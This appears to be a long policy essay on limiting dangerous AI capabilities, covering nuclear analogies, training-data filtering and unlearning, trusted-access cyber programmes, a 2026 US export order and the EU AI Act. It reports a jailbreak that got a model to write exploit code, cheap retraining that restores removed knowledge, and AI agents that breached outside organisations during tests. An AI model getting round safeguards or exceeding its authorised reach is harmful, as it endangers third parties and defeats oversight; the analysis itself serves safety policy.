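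This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but a weak one for copying nuclear policies. If a good fit counts in the analogy's favour and a bad fit counts as a lesson, no result can count against it. Hatz also included only works that engage with nuclear history in some depth and make recommendations for AI, which probably left out many people who think the comparison is a waste of time. Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear precedent partly because AI researchers already know its ideas, which isn't evidence that the precedent fits.

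The conflict between catching cheats and keeping secrets carries over from nuclear technology to AI, since it comes from rivalry and would arise with any technology. Controlling a scarce input also carries over, but only for new models that need a lot of computing power. Once someone releases a model's weights, controls on chips can't undo the release. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

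Numerical thresholds work less well for AI than for nuclear fuel. The laws of physics determine how much enrichment a bomb needs, so reactor fuel enriched to 4% cannot be made to explode like a bomb. The computing power needed to train an AI system with a given ability, however, falls as researchers find better methods. If it halved every year, a limit set today would, after five years, permit a system that would now take 32 times the limit to train. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. Daley points out that developers can also make some models more capable without a new training run, by giving them more computing time to answer each question.

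The rocket case offers some hope that permitted and restricted AI systems could become easier to tell apart. One of the studies in Hatz's review recommends deliberately making them look different so that inspectors can check them later. But missiles became recognisable without anyone asking for it, because armies wanted to protect them from attack. With AI, the incentives may discourage separation, since it is often cheaper to share chips and models between many uses than to keep a separate set for each.

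Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where countries can't agree to limit a technology, they might agree to limit certain acts, as the Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. Such a rule for AI would need no inspectors in data centres. But other countries could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, and only if they could trace who did it, which is often difficult with a cyberattack.

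The dead zone applies to treaties between rivals. High integration matters less when a government regulates its own companies, because it can inspect a data centre without revealing secrets to an enemy. Low distinguishability still matters, as the Allies found after the First World War. They could force a defeated Germany to accept inspections, but many of its 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. Inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but one company still made artillery while claiming to develop railways.

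## Can a dangerous capability be left out of an AI model without losing the useful ones?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, owns a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn. After the organisers of a Swiss conference asked the company how somebody might misuse its software, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins reversed the program's toxicity setting, and it listed thousands of toxins. Their 2022 article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reports that the list included VX and other known nerve agents, although the training data had contained none of them.

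MegaSyn could avoid poisons only because it could predict which molecules were poisonous. Without that ability, it would have been harder to misuse but also worse at finding safe medicines. Deleting the known nerve agents from its training data wouldn't have made it harder to misuse, because the data didn't include them.

Developers can remove more from a general language model without losing useful abilities, because most of what it can do has nothing to do with poisons. Researchers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data, making a finished model "unlearn" it, and confining what the model learns from it to a part of the network that they later delete. These methods try to remove the dangerous ability, which remains in a model that is only trained to refuse.

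### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, so it should learn little about a subject that the text leaves out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). They filtered the text in two stages:

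1. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, puts the list at about 6,000 terms and the collection at over 400 million documents.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents.

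Even the full two-stage process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers then gave the models a public test whose questions cover subjects close to biological weapons but are not dangerous themselves.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | about 25% |
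| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

After filtering, the model did no better than guessing when it had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice version, it still scored 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 without filtering. Some of those 10 points may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test. The researchers removed the questions that other models could guess, but they may not have removed every clue.

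The strictest filter also lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points. Most of that loss seems avoidable, because a less strict version, which used the classifier in the last phase of training, scored 44.8% on general knowledge and 34.0% on the hazardous multiple-choice questions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a weaker result when it filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the model's lead over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, while the model kept its useful abilities. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, that would be like falling from 40% to 35%.

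Dangerous and harmless text often appear in the same document, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show much dangerous ability, so they tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models did slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

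Filtering also worked better on larger models. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

A low score on a "hazardous" test can also mean that a model has lost useful knowledge. One sample question in the test that O'Brien and colleagues used is about which viruses deliver genes into cells efficiently, which gene therapists need to know. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff therefore applies within the removed subject as well as in neighboring ones.

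### Models of DNA and proteins

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as a test case for filtering because of this exclusion. But it is hard to tell how much the exclusion achieved, because there is no otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained with those viruses included.

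In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared protein models trained with viral proteins to models trained without them. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The unfiltered models' predictions improved from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models, trained without viral proteins, got 99% of that improvement on other proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

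This separation is less clean than it looks. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. The tests also measure skill with viral proteins in general, which vaccine designers need too, so a model that keeps all its skill with non-viral proteins can still become much less useful to them.

### Unlearning

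Filtering training data can't help with a model that already exists, and training a new one is expensive. Unlearning changes the existing model instead. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. The simplest reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the dangerous text, but this tends to damage unrelated skills too. Another pushes the model's internal response to a dangerous subject towards random noise.

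O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material. Circuit-breaking was slightly better at preventing correct answers to the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and both methods had similarly small effects on general skills. But when the researchers continued training the models on unrelated text, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models didn't. Circuit-breaking had apparently hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

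### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filters need accurate labels, which are hard to get for hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless.

Shilov and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, developed a method that tolerates more mistakes, called selective gradient masking. Before training starts, they reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. The training then depends on the label:

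- If a text is labelled dangerous, only the reserved part learns from it.
- If a text is labelled safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- If the label is uncertain, the whole network learns as usual.

After training, the developers set the reserved part to zero. They can also keep an intact copy for people they trust.

Most of what the network learns from dangerous text with an uncertain label ends up in the reserved part, which already handles that subject, even though the whole network could learn from it. The researchers showed this using Spanish as a harmless substitute for dangerous text. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. The network outside the reserved part learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would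 learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the total.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of skill in other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It also kept more chemistry and medicine than a model trained on data from which a strict filter had removed those subjects along with biology. Reaching the same general skill took about 5% more computing. The model was far too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured only how well it predicted text. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ethan Roland and others that extended this line of work to models with up to 5 billion parameters.

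Moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to do this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The masking rule keeps dangerous material from entering the original experts, but it doesn't remove what they have already learned. With this rule alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the researchers deleted the experts meant to hold that knowledge. Two further steps, which push the old knowledge towards the removable experts, reduced what was left.

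### How long does a removal last?

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can train it further, and enough training on the missing subject brings the ability back. The table shows how much text models needed to catch up with one from which the subject was never removed.

| Experiment | Method | Tokens of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning | 13 million |
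| | Filtering | 85 to 92 million |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| *DETER*, medicine, about 1 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.1 million |
| | Filtering plus suppression | 2.1 million |

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which is training that actively pushes the model away from the removed subject. Adding suppression made the removal last about 20 times as long, but further training on 2.1 million tokens, only 0.01% of the original training data, still undid it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted further training on up to about 300 million tokens.

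The figures for filtering range from 0.1 million to about 300 million, so they are a poor guide to how long a removal would last in a new model. The experiments removed different subjects and measured recovery in different ways. Within a single experiment, where comparisons are more reliable, filtering clearly outlasts unlearning. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering lasted up to 13 times as long as a leading unlearning method.

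Even the most durable removals of a capability are cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. Doing the same to the largest of their own protein models cost less than $80, although the cost rose with model size.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens isn't much, since someone able to do a little of this training could easily do more. They argue that getting good training material may be the real obstacle. The public test they used and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Collecting it takes expertise, and a person with that expertise needs the model less.

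This reply is good for text but weaker for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. The missing capability may also need to be restored only once. If one skilled person does this and publishes the model, everyone else can download it. Filtering therefore offers more protection when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, where it controls any further training.

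Filtering can also be bypassed without changing the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. This may not help someone much if they can already find the right passage, but it matters more when a model can search the web by itself. Circuit-breaking was better at preventing models from using supplied passages, so the two methods complement each other. No defence in the study held up when the researchers combined further training with supplied passages.

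### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

All these methods assume that developers can identify the dangerous material. Barez and colleagues argue that this is often impossible. While a single fact may come from a few identifiable documents, a capability arises when a model combines many facts and skills, most of them harmless and worth keeping. For instance, a model stripped of every example of a security exploit might still construct one using basic programming skills. Showing that a model can no longer produce the removed facts therefore doesn't prove that it has lost the capability.

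MegaSyn arrived at nerve agents from data that didn't include them. The evidence from protein models is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on permitted, non-viral data, it recovered between a third and two-thirds of the viral skill it had lost, depending on the test. But when they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly stayed bad at those families despite learning from the others. Rathi and Radford's models also failed medical exams after learning plenty of biology.

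These results support a modest version of the argument, in which removing the dangerous material can take away much of the ability but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. The experiments are a weak test of what a stronger model could do. The largest language model tested had 6.9 billion parameters and wasn't competitive even with others of its size. A model that reasons better should be able to rebuild more of the ability from the same harmless material.

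### Why cybersecurity is harder than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language, which a model can produce without any specialist facts.

Hacking ability seems to lie somewhere in between. Some of it is specialist knowledge, such as how a particular piece of malware hides, and a filter might remove that. But the central skill is finding flaws in software, which a model can learn from ordinary code, bug reports and programming lessons. Suppose a bank's website shows customers somebody else's account if they change one number in the web address. An employee who notices this flaw can fix it, but a thief can use it to steal data, so a model that can't find the flaw can't help either of them.

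Such a model might also write unsafe code. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a detailed understanding of security flaws could stop a model from recognising and avoiding them. Rathi and Radford offer some reassurance. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A coding assistant has to make the finer kind of distinction, between safe code and very similar unsafe code.

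Experts disagree about how far filtering training data can help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to training data an effective way to limit knowledge of both cyber and biological attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. The second view fits the evidence better, because *Deep Ignorance*, which the *Consensus* cites in support of choosing training data carefully, measured hazardous knowledge only in biology.

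Biology has the same problem in a milder form. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2's internal representations to look for antibiotic resistance and other dangerous traits in mixed samples of DNA. Given one stretch of DNA with a resistance gene and one without, their best detector ranked the one with the gene higher about 98% of the time. For traits that help bacteria cause disease, the figure was 83%. Evo 2's developers had excluded many viruses from its training data but kept bacteria. Filtering out harmful bacteria too might have made the model less useful for detecting them.

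## Can dangerous AI capabilities be reserved for vetted users?

A model that can find a flaw in a bank's website is useful to the bank and to a thief, and removing that ability takes it away from both. AI companies have therefore begun to use an approach known as trusted access, in which they leave such abilities in their models but offer them only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

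A request to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use to break in) rarely reveals its purpose, so OpenAI also looks at who is asking, as its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains.

### How trusted access works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, covers each stage of such a scheme:

1. Blocking: anyone can use the public models, but automated classifiers stop requests that look like hacking.
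2. Identity: an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. Purpose: applicants describe their security work. Firms that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find the weak points, need evidence such as a professional accreditation.
4. Tiers: approved users meet fewer blocks, depending on the work they do.
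5. Monitoring and withdrawal: users must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or end their access at any time "in our sole discretion".

The first step blocks a lot of honest work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that the classifiers are less likely to miss a harmful one.

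Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. Users approved for cyber work, such as penetration testers, face the same biology safeguards as everyone else. Outside the models, some suppliers of synthetic DNA vet their customers.

### The cyber schemes of 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only programme for teams that needed more access. In April it added further tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work. OpenAI released a successor in limited preview in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

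Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model would go to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies and reportedly NATO, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

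Anthropic also ran a programme that gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on its less powerful models. It merged the two programmes on 6 October (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Scheme | Who qualifies | How many | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and teams that verify themselves as defenders | Broad by design | Fewer refusals on defensive work |
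| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Highly verified defenders | A smaller group | A more permissive model |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (April to October) | Organisations that secure critical software or infrastructure | About 50, then about 200 | Claude Mythos, for finding and fixing flaws |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, software maintainers and individual researchers | No default limit | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
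| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | Up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users each | The fewest blocks |

OpenAI blocks some requests even at its highest access tiers, such as requests to steal passwords or break into a third party's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

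Anthropic tested its tiers on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each. The results below are from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
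| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. The rate for the Red Team tier is 68%, so on these tasks that tier provides essentially the whole capability. Safety then depends on admitting the right people and noticing if one of them misuses it.

The Defense tier is a real intermediate step, but all four attempts that escaped a block succeeded. With so few cases, several of which could be repeats of one challenge, the 8% rate is only a rough estimate. The test also doesn't measure how easily an impostor could get approved, or how much legitimate defensive work the Defense tier still blocks.

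### The US government steps in

In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. The main events were as follows:

- 9 June: Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for vetted partners, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported.
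- 12 June: the government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone in the world.
- 26 June: the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic called them "trusted", according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.
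- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same demonstration. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 kept very little from an attacker. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government made its own case hard to judge. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the only evidence came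 verbally. A published explanation was more important because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

Nationality is also a poor way to sort users by danger. The order cut off a British hospital's security team, for example, but didn't name American criminals. It could still have a lasting effect on developers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need systems for checking where their users come from.

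Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. It promised the government early access to its most advanced models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

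The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Other critics asked how officials decided which organisations to trust. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical evidence.

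### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best argument for the schemes is that defenders have used them to find software flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both.

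Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

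Far fewer flaws have been fixed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, or about 7% of the vulnerabilities. That share may be too low, since the partners didn't all sort their findings in the same way and some patches may have gone unreported. But it fits Anthropic's (2026) statement, two days after announcing the expanded programme, that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

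Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until defenders fix it, and a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief. The figures also can't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because partners might have found some of the flaws with a public model and attackers might never have found others.

### Who gets left out?

Trusted access is hardest on people who do legitimate work but can't easily prove it. Independent researchers can join Anthropic's lowest tier but not the one for penetration testing, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. In early December 2026, Anthropic's reviews for the penetration testing tier were taking longer than its two-week target. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected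 to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

Access may not help organisations that lack the staff to use it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew (*Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*) that operators of critical infrastructure find it very difficult to patch their systems. She thinks it is unclear how much Glasswing will help people with fewer resources. She also asks whether AI companies should set the terms of security partnerships that governments used to help run.

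Anthropic's partial answer is to give smaller defenders the model's results without access to the model itself. Since August 2026, business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting people direct the model themselves. That is probably true, but an attacker would also start with a list of flaws. The scanner is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can get a copy of open-source code.

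Vetting can also fail in the other direction, and there have been press reports of people using a restricted model without permission.

### Wide or narrow access?

In April 2026 the two companies argued for nearly opposite approaches. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argued for giving defenders broad access to advanced tools, with more access for those who had earned more trust. The people who protect the world's software range from employees of large companies to volunteers, and OpenAI doesn't think a short list of partners can cover them. OpenAI had also predicted that capable models from other developers would soon be widely available, so withholding its own models would mostly keep them from defenders.

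Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Releasing it to everyone immediately would have given it to attackers before anyone could fix those flaws. Giving access to a few partners can still protect many people, because a fix to Linux or a popular browser reaches everyone who installs the update.

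The disagreement therefore depends partly on where the dangerous flaws are. Narrow access works well for software that a few organisations maintain and billions of people use. It does little for a hospital with old equipment or a company that wrote its own payroll system, since no Glasswing partner is likely to look at those systems. The companies were also talking about different models, so they may have disagreed partly about how dangerous each one was.

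By October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies looked much more alike. OpenAI had kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. Anthropic was letting individuals with a paid account and a record of security work apply for a Mythos model, and it promised a decision in about two days.

Anthropic had loosened its limit a great deal in six months. Some of this was justified, because the original worry was a lack of good safeguards, and the company could later show that its Defense tier blocked most multistage attacks. But the timing was sometimes awkward. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after saying, at the start of June, that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

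### How long does a restriction matter?

A company can vet its users only while it controls the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without being vetted. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). On that estimate, defenders have a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months from the start of Glasswing in April.

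The pace of repairs suggests that defenders could lose that lead before they finish fixing the flaws. If they released 9,300 patches in the six months to October, they were fixing about 1,550 flaws a month. At that rate, the 33,000 most serious flaws would take about 21 months, even if defenders ignored the rest. This estimate is crude, because one patch can fix several flaws and the work may speed up. Users also have to install each patch, which adds more time.

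The restriction still has value, because later open-weight models can't exploit serious flaws that were fixed during the lead if the target computer has been updated. It is best understood as Toner's "adaptation buffer", and its value depends on how quickly defenders use it. A similar delay might achieve less in biology, where there is no equivalent of a software patch and a new vaccine can take years to develop and distribute.

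The lag also varies with the task. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so there was no lead left to protect for flaws that simple. This is only weak evidence about how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos at its hardest work.

### Vetting the user does not bind the system

Trusted access assumes that a model will be trustworthy if its user is. That assumption mostly holds for older technologies, because they can't make plans of their own. A germ can escape from a well-run laboratory, but not by planning to, and a centrifuge enriches uranium only as far as its operators set it to.

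AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, can do things nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests set up incorrectly.

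Identity checks would not have prevented either incident, because the unauthorised attacks on outsiders happened during authorised tests. Preventing such incidents requires limits on what the system can reach, whoever is using it. Anthropic's two higher tiers require one such limit, controls on outgoing network connections, but applicants only have to attest that these controls are in place. The Defense tier doesn't require them.

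## Can law and contracts confine AI to low-risk applications?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly limits what people can use AI for, whereas trusted access limits who can use a model. The Act is the main attempt so far to regulate AI by application, and it sorts uses into tiers according to the harm they could do.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring, guessing employees' emotions | Illegal, with some exceptions |
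| High-risk uses (mainly Annex III) | Screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing asylum claims | Legal if the maker and user meet a list of duties |
| Uses that need disclosure | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | No new duties |

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. In most cases the maker checks its own compliance. AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, is also high-risk.

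A system in one of the Annex III areas can still escape these duties. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk because it only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- flags departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, for a person to review
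- prepares for somebody else's assessment, for instance by translating documents

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. So a program that puts CVs into a standard format may be exempt, but one that ranks candidates is not.

The maker decides whether the exception applies. It must record its reasons and register the system, and regulators can overrule it. This avoids burdening makers of harmless software, but a company that wrongly exempts itself may go unnoticed until somebody complains.

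### Face recognition in every tier

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The same method can unlock a phone or pick a protester out of a crowd, so these uses are very hard to separate by technical means. The Act instead separates them by their circumstances.

| Use | Treatment | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking your own phone | Not high-risk | It only confirms that you are who you claim to be |
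| Police searching recorded footage for a suspect | High-risk | It identifies someone at a distance, after the event |
| A shop scanning customers live for known thieves | High-risk, and often illegal under data protection law | It is live, but not for law enforcement |
| Police scanning a street live | Prohibited, with exceptions | It is live, public and for law enforcement |
| Scraping photos from the internet to build a face database | Prohibited for everyone | The source of the images |
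| An army identifying people at a checkpoint | Outside the Act | The military purpose |

Confirming one person's identity is less risky than scanning a crowd live, partly because it involves only one comparison. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a police camera in a day, and the system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of them to a list of suspects. It will flag about 50 innocent people, even if no suspect walks past. Live scanning may also discourage people from attending a protest.

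The police exceptions cover three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in crimes on a fixed list of serious offences. The country must first pass a law allowing such scans. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

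The line between live and recorded footage is less clear. The Act counts identification as "real-time" if it happens without significant delay, and the European Commission's guidance suggests that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the scene. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was only a petty offence. Critics said this would break the ban on live identification. Whether it did depended partly on how quickly the police matched the pictures, which marchers could not know.

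### Why general-purpose models broke the scheme

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products did one job. A product's risk tier depended on its intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. The same general-purpose model might write a limerick, rank job applicants and produce a manipulative advertisement. If regulators classified it by its most dangerous use, it would count as high-risk even when used for harmless tasks. If they classified it by the developer's stated purpose, the developer could avoid stating a risky one.

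A company that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of the system's maker. A recruitment firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's model is therefore responsible for the tool. But the firm can't inspect the model's training data or retrain the model to remove a bias, so legislators also put duties on the model's developer.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

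### Should the law regulate uses or models?

France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped these extra duties in November 2023. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself, and preferred codes of conduct for model developers. France and Germany also had young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that stood to gain from lighter rules.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can make a motor that works in a blender but not in a bomb, so he thinks the law should regulate the finished product. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed a California bill on large models, partly because it would have applied whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings. Regulating the finished product also spares developers from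 predicting everything their customers might do.

Supporters of rules for models reply that an AI model, unlike a motor, might explain how to build a bomb. Rules about uses work on employers and banks, which regulators can identify and fine, but someone who wants to make a nerve agent will ignore them. Only the developer can test a model for the ability to help make weapons before release, and this testing matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights.

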